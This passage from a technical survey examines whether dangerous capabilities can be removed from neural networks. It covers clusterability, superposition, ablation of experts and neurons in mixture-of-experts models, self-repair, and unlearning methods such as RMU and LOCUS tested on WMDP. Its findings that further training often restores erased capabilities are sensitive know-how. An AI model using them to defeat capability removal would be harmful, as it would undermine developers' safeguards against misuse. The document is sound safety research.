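| Clothing | No | 47% | 50% |
| Clothing | Yes | 43% | 50% |

In three of these four conditions, all ten networks were more clusterable than every one of their 320 shuffled versions, and in the fourth, seven of the ten were. The effect is reliable but small. Even in the best case, 43% of a cluster's edge strength leads out of it, which is far larger than Simon's ε. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), whose description of the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense" also fits the later results.

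Filan and colleagues found a similar result in larger image classifiers. Six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffles. One of the six, Inception-V3, was also quite clusterable in absolute terms, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches. Medium-sized networks usually passed the test only if they had been trained with both dropout and pruning.

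The clusters may not correspond to abilities. In one experiment, networks were trained to add two digits shown side by side, so they could use separate neurons for each half of the image. The gap in clusterability between these networks and their shuffles was larger than for networks shown two copies of the same digit, which suggests that clusters can follow the structure of a task. But *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also reports on networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. That task has no meaningful parts, yet all of those trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffles.

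Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised their modularity scores by making units within each cluster behave like near-copies of one another, so this result is also less encouraging than the scores suggest. The near-copies do no harm if they are all inside the part we want to remove, but any outside it would break the condition that there is no copy elsewhere.

In the dissertation *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) argues that clusters are useful only if they have some functional relevance. Some of the dissertation's clusters were more important to the network's performance and more consistent in what they responded to than random groups of neurons, but others were not.

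### Building clusters on purpose

If ordinary training does not produce well-separated clusters, a developer can reward the network for forming them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured clusterability as

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

An ordinary image classifier divided into two clusters had a *C* of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Because *C* squares the weights, small weights count for less, and the four-unit graph above has a *C* of 0.99 even though 10% of its edge strength crosses between clusters. A score of 0.6 therefore indicates a great deal of interaction between the clusters.

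They then trained networks to keep *C* high and the ordinary loss low, usually with four clusters in each layer. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) with every component completely divided into clusters. In an image classifier, the training also produced smaller circuits, the sets of connections that the network needs to recognise each type of object. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average. The forbidden connections made up only 0.37% of all parameters, so removing them cannot account for the difference, and training must have reorganised the rest.

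The clusters did not specialise any more than before. Some clusters in the image classifier were necessary for recognising particular objects, such as trucks, but this was also true of the ordinary network. In a small Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised by topic in either version, and the clustered model performed worse. This is not very surprising, because the training penalises connections between clusters without rewarding the network for putting related knowledge in the same cluster.

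The clustered training may have reduced duplication, though. In GPT-2, an older language model, a single cluster was usually not enough to predict a text sample correctly. For the samples where one was enough, the ordinary model often had three or four clusters that could each predict the sample alone, while the clustered model mostly had one or two. Fewer duplicates would help with removal, even if each cluster still covers a mixture of subjects.

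Lange and colleagues cite similar evidence from Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman, who found in 2021 that even extremely sparse connections between modules do not always give the modules separate functions. Sparse connections can still carry the information that matters, and two modules can each learn the whole task. Weak coupling and selectivity therefore need separate tests, as in the five removability conditions.

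*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on a network's behaviour instead of its connections. The test applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It checks whether a set of components can together reproduce the original network's decisions, especially on inputs close to the boundary between two categories, where a small change can alter the answer. The components must also be clearly smaller than the original and overlap with one another by less than a fixed limit, because otherwise several copies of the whole network would pass.

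Language transformers mostly passed this test, but image networks often failed it. The language result is promising, though the transformers only had to sort text into a few categories, which is much simpler than writing it. Because the components may overlap up to a limit, each can keep its own copy of something they shared in the original network. A pass therefore shows that the network's behaviour can be divided, but its original parameters may still be entangled.

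### Superposition and the choice of basis

So far, the units have been neurons. But the same network can look more or less clearly divided into parts depending on the basis, the set of directions we use to describe its activations.

Suppose each of two units updates to 0.55 of its own old value plus 0.45 of the other's. The units look strongly coupled in this basis. If we instead describe the system by the sum of the two values and the difference between them, the coupling is zero, because the sum stays constant and the difference shrinks to a tenth of its previous value at each step.

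Every linear system with symmetric coupling, like Simon's building, has a basis with no coupling, so we learn very little by finding one. For removal, the directions also have to correspond to something we want to keep or delete. In an MLP layer, neurons are a good place to start because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and describing the layer in another basis would mix those functions. The residual stream has no such preferred units. We could rotate all its directions and adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the model would produce the same outputs, apart from complications caused by rescaling steps.

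Superposition is a hypothesis about how a network could represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being about virology. If each feature has its own direction and the directions are nearly at right angles, a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at a time. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition would cause polysemanticity, but so would perfectly separate features whose directions don't line up with the neurons.

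If the features are separate but rotated, an investigator can change the basis to match their directions and delete one feature without affecting the rest. If they are in superposition, no rotation separates them all. For example, three features can share two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. Deleting the direction of one then removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others. In thousands of dimensions, the overlap between any two features can be far smaller, but it can still add up over many features.

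The standard view in 2023 was that neurons were the wrong units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's activations into a larger number of features that they hoped would each have a single meaning.

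### Are the neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence in 2019. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer. Almost none had been interpretable in the original. The cat and car neuron responded to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

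The essay makes a similar argument about language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay proposes that most of the remaining confusion comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its job to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

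Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models.

Experiments by other researchers have since supported parts of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, not only what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model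 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, such as whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs or plays a single causal role. A unit can pass one test and fail another. For example, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs but produces the same output, adding the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In some networks, combinations of neurons also give better explanations than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds this in AlexNet,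 an early image classifier.

The newer evidence suggests that the strong claim, that networks pack unrelated concepts into neurons more or less at random, is unlikely to hold for the MLP layers of current language models. This helps anyone trying to understand those layers, but it doesn't show whether a capability can be removed.

### Clean neurons and separable capabilities

A neuron can have a single clear function that many capabilities depend on. For example, a neuron that detects viral proteins might contribute to both pathogen design and vaccine research, so removing it could impair both. Whether a dangerous capability can be removed selectively therefore depends on how the model uses sets of neurons together.

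Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an investigator can interpret them, but the fact is still spread across many of them. A capability such as designing experiments draws on many facts and skills, so we expect it to be at least as widely spread.

Sparsity could help, because two capabilities that each use few neurons are less likely to share them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its chosen experts at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss. From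 the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

The falling share matters more for accidental overlap. If two subjects each used a random 38% of the neurons, 38% of the neurons serving one would also serve the other. With a share of 21.5%, the overlap would be 21.5%. But real subjects don't use neurons at random, and a whole subject uses more neurons than a single token does. The rising number means an investigator has more neurons to identify and test.

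If Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, overlap should be worst between related subjects. If superposition were arbitrary, deleting virology could damage poetry, which would be easy to notice and perhaps easy to repair. A neuron that has grown from one concept into its neighbours would instead tie virology to immunology and vaccine research, the abilities a developer most wants to keep. The essay also reports that in smaller networks a single neuron covers a broad concept, such as cars in general, and in larger ones it divides into neurons for specific cars. If so, capabilities would be easier to remove precisely from large models. Testing this prediction requires ablation, which the next section covers.

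### The residual stream as a shared medium

The residual stream complicates measuring coupling, as consumption does in Simon's economy. A graph that included the stream as a unit would have strong edges everywhere.

The direct coupling between two neurons depends on how much the direction in which one writes overlaps with the direction from which the other reads. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, which is weak enough for most purposes. But if 10,000 earlier neurons are all active at a strength of 1, and their effects have random signs, the total interference is typically about 1.6, enough to mask an intended signal of 1. If only 100 of them are active, it falls to about 0.16. A network can therefore keep thousands of parts nearly separate in one shared channel, but only while few of them are active.

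Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, uses a similar argument about noise to predict where superposition occurs. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. This would reconcile clean neurons with the older evidence for overlapping features. It would also mean that deleting a direction from the stream risks more collateral damage than switching off neurons.

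Directions in the residual stream may not behave like separate parts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it to the activations. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to produce such effects, so they don't show how often a model uses its directions this way. But they show that measuring two directions separately is not enough to predict their combined effect.

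### Answering and further training

Simon's two propositions could be applied to a network by treating the forward pass, when the weights are fixed, as the short run and further training, when they change, as the long run. This mapping is the report's own interpretation. Parts that hardly interact while the model computes an answer can still affect what the others learn during training.

The mathematics supports part of this comparison. Close to a minimum of the loss, let *δ*(*t*) be the list of distances between the parameters and their best values after *t* steps of gradient descent. Then

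*δ*(*t* + 1) ≈ (*I* − *ηH*) *δ*(*t*)

where *η* is the step size and *H* is the Hessian for the parameters. This is a linear system like those that Simon and Ando studied. If the large entries of *H* fall into blocks, parameters in different blocks learn almost independently at first and affect one another only later. So the Hessian is the natural stand-in for Simon's matrix in the long run, whereas in the short run we need the effect of one part's output on another's.

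These two matrices can disagree completely. Suppose that two parts of a network add their outputs, *a* and *b*, to the residual stream, and the correct total is 1:

loss = ½(*a* + *b* − 1)²

At first *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Neither part takes the other's output as input, so their coupling in the forward pass is zero. Deleting the first part drops the total to 0, and further training then raises *b*. With a step size of 0.1, the shortfall shrinks by 10% at each step, so *b* passes 0.5 after seven steps and reaches 0.99 after 44. Every entry of the Hessian is 1, so in training each part is as tightly coupled to the other as it is to itself.

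The stream makes this kind of recovery possible throughout a transformer. An error at the end of the model passes back to every component that adds to the stream, so any component with the necessary information can learn to supply what is missing. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. If the pieces of a deleted capability remain in other neurons, further training may restore it just by reconnecting them.

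Simon's second proposition also has a counterpart in the example. The surviving part learns from the total, *a* + *b*, and needs no other information about the deleted part, just as one room in the building responds to the average temperature of the other.

The comparison has limits. In the building, a single matrix governs both the short run and the long run, and the long run arrives on its own. A network's long run begins only when someone trains it again, and what happens then depends on the data. If the deleted part was inactive on ordinary text, training on ordinary text produces no error to correct, and the capability may not return. Training on virology produces that error immediately. Long answers also blur the line between short run and long run, because small disturbances can build up over them while the weights stay fixed.

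## Does ablating part of an ordinary network remove just one capability?

Ablating part of an ordinary network can damage one capability much more than others, but it rarely damages only that one. Researchers have found selective parts in small networks and at least one in a large language model. In most other cases, the ablation also harmed related abilities, or nobody tested those abilities.

### What an ablation can show

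If a model fails a task once a researcher switches off one of its parts, the model needed that part for the task. But it may need the same part for other tasks too. Switching off a model's first layer, for example, would ruin its ability to write poetry as well as its ability to answer virology questions. To measure how selective the removal is, the researcher also has to test the abilities that should survive.

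Removing any large part of a network does some harm, so the comparison needs a control. The usual one is to remove the same number of units at random. The number has to match because damage does not grow in proportion to the number of units removed. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, removed neurons at random from the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Removing 10% of the experts' neurons reduced the share of problems the model solved on HumanEval, a programming test, from 87% to 84%. Removing 25% reduced it to less than 1%.

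The result also depends on what replaces the part's output. Using the mean often disrupts the network less than using zero, because the mean preserves the part's constant contribution. A third method, resample ablation, substitutes the output that the same part produced on an unrelated text, so later layers receive a realistic value. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compared all three methods on attention heads in a small model. Zeroing one head sometimes raised the score of the correct next token even though the head had been helping to predict it, because the missing output changed the scale of the residual stream. Resampling is useful for finding out what a part does, but a developer who wants to remove the part permanently has to replace its output with zero or another constant.

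### Small networks and early language models

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the individual weights that a network needs for one subtask. They froze a trained network and then trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight, with a reward for deleting as many weights as possible. The mask keeps the weights that the subtask needs, and inverting the mask deletes them.

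Some of their networks learned to add two separate pairs of numbers. When the researchers deleted the weights for one pair, average accuracy on that pair fell to between 2% and 21%, while accuracy on the other stayed between 92% and 100%. The deletion was very selective, but it left the networks still able to add. One set of weights could have handled both pairs, yet the networks learned addition twice because the pairs arrived at different inputs. A language model might likewise learn a dangerous skill once from English papers and again from Chinese ones, and deleting one copy would leave the other.

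*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used masks on tasks that combine two judgements. In one, a network had to pick the odd one out of four images according to whether one shape was inside another and whether the two touched. In many networks, deleting the weights for one judgement damaged it more than the other. But one network seemed to use a small group of weights to judge contact while spreading its judgement of number more widely, and three of the results were no different from those for untrained networks with random weights. A search through so many possible masks can find a useful subnetwork almost anywhere, so the search needs a control as well as the ablation.

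Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove a whole capability, writing computer code, from language models. They gave each neuron a score:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + a small constant)

The researchers usually measured a neuron's importance by its average activation, ignoring sign. They deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated. In a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, an older model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 5%. Reducing accuracy on code by about 80% reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. The loss on general text therefore rose from about a seventh of the loss on code to about a quarter as they deleted more neurons.

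They also found that Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. This is discouraging because dangerous biology resembles ordinary biology more closely than code resembles general text.

### Six expert families in Command A+

A mixture-of-experts model is divided into parts by design, so it seems a better candidate for clean removal. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (June 2026) on Command A+, an open model from Cohere. The model has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one expert that is always active and 128 others. A small component, the router, scores those 128 and sends each token to eight of them.

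The researchers recorded which experts the router favoured for different kinds of text. From this they chose six families of 16 experts, for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They fixed the families and their expected roles before ablating anything, so they could not pick out successful families afterwards. To ablate a family, they stopped the router from choosing its experts at any layer. Each token still went to eight experts, with the next-best ones replacing any removed.

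A family had to pass two tests to count as a module. Removing it had to do more harm to its own kind of text than removing 16 random experts, and the damage elsewhere had to stay within a limit:

largest rise in loss elsewhere / rise in loss on its own text ≤ 1/3

The table gives the main results, with ratios calculated from the rounded figures. The third column shows the rise that a family had to exceed to beat random removal.

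| Family removed | Rise in loss on its own text | Threshold from random removal | Largest rise elsewhere | Ratio | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
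| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

For Arabic, the ratio is 0.43/1.80, or 0.24, which is well below the limit of a third. For Spanish it is 0.43/1.29, or 0.33, and for code it is 0.17/0.49, or 0.35. In the unrounded data, Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009. The count of three passes means little, because a limit of 0.3 would have excluded Spanish and a limit of 0.4 would have included code.

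To allow for uncertainty, the strict rule uses a 95% range for each rise in loss, which the researchers calculated by resampling their test texts many times. A family passes only if the top of the range for damage elsewhere is less than a third of the bottom of the range for the family's own text. For Arabic, the bottom of the range was 1.73, so the limit was 0.58. For Spanish, it was 1.23, so the limit was 0.41, and the estimated damage elsewhere was already too high at 0.43. Mathematics had a limit of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.08, so it failed only because the estimate was imprecise. More test questions might have let it pass on this measure.

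Even the Arabic family is not as separable as a developer would like. The rise of 1.80 means the model gave the correct Arabic token about a sixth of its former probability, on a geometric average, while the rise of 0.43 for English means correct English tokens lost about a third of theirs. Some of the damage to English may come from losing any 16 experts, since removing random experts also did harm. The rule also compared languages only with other languages, so passing it does not show that the model kept its mathematical ability.

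### Why mathematics and general reasoning entangle

Salomone and colleagues measured the damage in four ways: accuracy on test questions, loss on the wording of problems, loss on correct solutions, and loss on ordinary text in each language. For most families, the conclusion depended on the measure.

Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The ratio of the MMLU-Pro drop to the mathematics drop is 0.69, compared with 0.22 using the loss on correct solutions.

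The two measures probably give different results because they require different amounts of reasoning. A hard question about drug doses or interest rates takes several steps, many of which a mathematics problem also needs, so removing the experts that carry out those steps lowers scores on both tests. Measuring the loss on a short correct answer only requires the model to assign that answer a probability, which it may do without much reasoning, so the loss barely reflects this shared dependence.

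Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily recognise. Salomone and colleagues suggest that features of the text separate more cleanly than computations do. If they are right, the vocabulary of virology may be easier to remove than the ability to plan an experiment. A model that had lost only the vocabulary could still help plan an experiment for someone who supplied the terms.

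For code, accuracy alone can mislead. Removing the code family of experts did not change the number of programming problems the model solved, but it raised the loss on the wording of code problems by 1.29 and on mathematics problems by 0.62. The test had only 60 programming problems, so either the model could do without these experts or the test was too small to show the effect.

The Spanish result depended on the choice of texts. Removing the Spanish family looked selective on FLoRes-200, a set of passages used to test translation, but it harmed Arabic performance on Wikipedia articles. The Spanish and Arabic families shared only two experts, the average overlap between two random sets of 16 from 128, so shared experts may not explain the harm to Arabic.

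These results come from one model, and the accuracy tests were small. There were 25 mathematics problems and 80 general questions, so the 16-point fall in mathematics amounts to four problems. The researchers first checked their routing analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it found the clear division between language experts and task experts that earlier work had reported. This suggests the analysis can detect separate families, but it does not test the ablations. They also repeated the ablations with the model's weights at higher precision, and again only Arabic passed the strict rule.

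The choice of families may have made modules harder to find. Each family appears to be one list of expert numbers applied at every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. Choosing the experts separately for each layer might have produced more selective families. The study shows that five plausible families are not clean modules, but it cannot rule out better ones, because there are about 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 16 experts from 128 in even a single layer. It also covers only ordinary training, and developers can train a model so that subsets of its experts work alone.

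### Neurons that cut across experts

If a capability uses a few neurons in each of many experts, removing whole experts will always take too much. Zhou and colleagues therefore ranked individual neurons in six mixture-of-experts models. For each subject, they scored a neuron by the total size of what it added to the residual stream:

importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × length of the neuron's output vector

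The routing weight is the share the router gives to the neuron's expert, and it is zero if the token is not sent to that expert. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of neurons. Samples on different subjects shared 15–24%, which is still well above the 6% expected by chance.

They then zeroed the top 10% of neurons for one subject at a time. The table shows the range of scores across the six models. The Chinese row covers two ablations, one based on ordinary Chinese writing and one on multiple-choice questions.

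| Test | Before | 10% removed at random | Top 10% for the subject removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 37–98% | 21–96% | 0% |
| MBPP (code) | 29–92% | 21–88% | 0–0.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 20–97% | 19–97% | 0–1.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 23–97% | 15–96% | 0–7.6% |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 37–84% | 35–83% | 24–77% |

These losses are much larger than any in the Command A+ study, and they are strong evidence that the removed neurons are necessary for their subject. They don't show that the neurons matter only for that subject, because Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on the subject whose neurons they had removed. For example, they did not report whether a model without its code neurons could still answer medical questions.

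The random control does not settle this either. A subject's top 10% includes neurons that are important for every subject, while a random 10% consists mostly of less important ones. A better control would remove the top neurons for medicine and then test the network on code. If its performance on code survived that but not the removal of the top neurons for code, the damage would be specific to the subject.

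The overlap between the lists suggests that collateral damage would be considerable. When each list held the top 6.25% of neurons, only 28–40% of the neurons on an average list appeared on none of the other eight. When each held the top 12.5%, the figure fell to 19–25%. Most subjects had two lists, one for ordinary writing and one for multiple-choice questions, so some of the overlap is between lists for the same subject. A developer could delete only the neurons unique to one list, but the large losses in the table came from deleting whole lists.

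The neurons a model needs for a subject can also depend on the format of the task. In Qwen3.5, removing the neurons for Chinese writing lowered the score on C-Eval, a multiple-choice test, from 84% to 77%, while removing the neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37%. But in mathematics, removing either set of neurons was enough to destroy performance. A developer who chooses neurons with a multiple-choice test about pathogens should therefore check that the model has also lost the ability to write about them.

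Removing Qwen1.5's neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised its accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, from 15% to 46%. The gain came from a change in how the model answered, not from new medical knowledge. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the ablated one mostly answered "yes" or "no".

### How later layers hide the damage

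A part can be important even if removing it has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It compared two measures of an attention layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's chosen answer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that score, including through every change this causes in later layers.

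The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers named this self-repair after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

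This model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and would have been an obvious explanation. The researchers conjectured that training itself sometimes damages components, so the network benefits from being able to work without them.

Rushing and Nanda found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text as well as factual questions. It was incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Some of it needs no backup component at all. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, *S*. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If *S*′ is the size after the ablation, the score of the correct token changes by

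(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original score is 15, the head had been adding 0.5 to it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair overall.

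Layers also correct one another when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of the seven model families examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it wrote. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the contribution often led the next layer to add something in the same direction as what was removed.

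Cancellation between layers makes ablation results harder to interpret. If a layer writes 1.0 in some direction and the next layer cancels 0.4 of it, deleting the first layer's output changes the total by only 0.6, even though the network has no spare copy of that output. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. They did not test mixture-of-experts models.

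Ablating a part may have a weak effect for at least two reasons, which have opposite consequences for removal. Later layers may have been cancelling the part's output, so it never contributed much to the answer. Or another part may take over once it is gone, so the capability is still there. Simon's matrix would not distinguish a system with weak links from one with strong links that compensate. McGrath and colleagues describe the layers they studied as loosely coupled because ablating one changed only a few later ones, but those few could respond strongly.

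Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of backup because the router can send tokens to other experts when some are blocked. Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the experts in Command A+ that were most heavily shared across different kinds of text. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse, because other experts could do much of what the blocked ones had done.

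Removing several parts together can expose this kind of redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer with 128 experts has 8,128 pairs. Pochinkov and Schoots instead recalculated their scores after each small cut, so that a backup could rank higher once it became active. This worked slightly better than a single large cut. Self-repair happens without any change to the weights, whereas relearning changes them, so an ablation that prevents self-repair may still not prevent relearning.

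### Selective damage without separate modules

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. They infer how the mind is organised from what patients can and can't do after a brain injury. If an injury destroys one ability and spares another, they might conclude that each has its own part of the brain. This inference assumes that damage to one component leaves the others working as before, an assumption the psychologist Martha Farah criticised in *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* (1994). In an interactive system, the surviving parts also behave differently after the damage, so the patient's behaviour does not directly reveal what the missing part did.

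Ablation can damage one task more than others because that task is more fragile. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhou and colleagues compared removing a random quarter of the neurons with removing the least important quarter. After random removal, the model scored only 7 to 13 points lower on five tests of language, general knowledge and medicine, but 70 to 95 points lower on the four tests of code and mathematics. The deleted neurons were a random sample, although these figures alone might suggest that they were a module for code and mathematics.

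One mistake can ruin a long answer. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.999, the whole solution is right 82% of the time. With a probability of 0.99, this falls to 13%. Multiple-choice tests need only a short answer, and guessing earns some marks. The near-zero scores for code and mathematics in the targeted ablations may partly reflect this difference between the tests too.

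Neuropsychologists try to rule out fragility by looking for a double dissociation, in which one injury harms task A more than task B and another harms B more than A. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), the cognitive scientist David Plaut showed that a double dissociation does not prove there are separate modules. He damaged an artificial network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to another set impaired concrete words more. But the network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. Concrete words had richer meanings in the model, so they relied more on the connections that helped it settle on a complete meaning.

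Spanish and Arabic in Command A+ also form a double dissociation, since removing either family harmed its own language at least three times as much as the other. The Spanish family still failed the strict rule. Such a result may be good enough for a developer, who needs to remove a capability but not to prove that it used separate parts of the network. But if the selectivity comes from two tasks relying on shared parts to different degrees, an untested task may rely on them differently, and it could fail after the removal or keep working when it was supposed to be removed.

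## Can a capability be found and erased after ordinary training?

Developers can lower a finished model's scores on a dangerous subject without much damage to its other abilities, but in most experiments so far, further training has restored at least part of the capability. Finding the responsible parameters first helps in some experiments but not in others. In one recent test, the researchers had chosen the capability's location themselves. Editing there worked well, but none of the practical methods they tried came close to finding it.

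### Two families of unlearning

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can continue until the model no longer writes sensible text. Gradient difference guards against this by also lowering the loss on the retain set.

In *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues describe SimNPO as the strongest current gradient-based method. It slows down as it succeeds. Leaving out a margin term, it gives each forget example the weight

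2*p*^β / (1 + *p*^β)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token of the unwanted answer, on a geometric average, and β is a setting. With β at 10, the weight is 0.52 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.002 when *p* is 0.5. At that point a ten-token answer has a probability of about one in a thousand, and the training has almost stopped, whether or not the knowledge behind the answer is gone.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations instead of its answers. In outline, it minimises

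‖*h*(forget text) − *c·u*‖² + α‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖²

Here *h* is the activation vector at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the same vector in the original model, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* and α are settings. On dangerous text, the training pushes the activations towards a meaningless vector, so later layers receive little useful information. On other text, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

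The other family of methods searches for the responsible parameters and then edits only those. A recent example is LOCUS, which Das and Roy (2026) introduced in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. They pair each dangerous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swap activations between the two, one component at a time, to see which components affect the score of the correct answer. Inside the most important components, they find the main directions in which the paired questions differ, and keep only the part of those directions that general text does not use. If the columns of *Q* are the resulting directions, each selected weight matrix becomes

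*W*′ = *W*(*I* − λ*QQ*ᵀ)

When λ is 1, the matrix no longer responds to anything along those directions. Short further training then raises the loss on the dangerous questions. This training changes only selected parameters and avoids changes likely to harm other abilities.

Das and Roy tested LOCUS on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

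| Method | Average WMDP accuracy | Other abilities retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Representation-based | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

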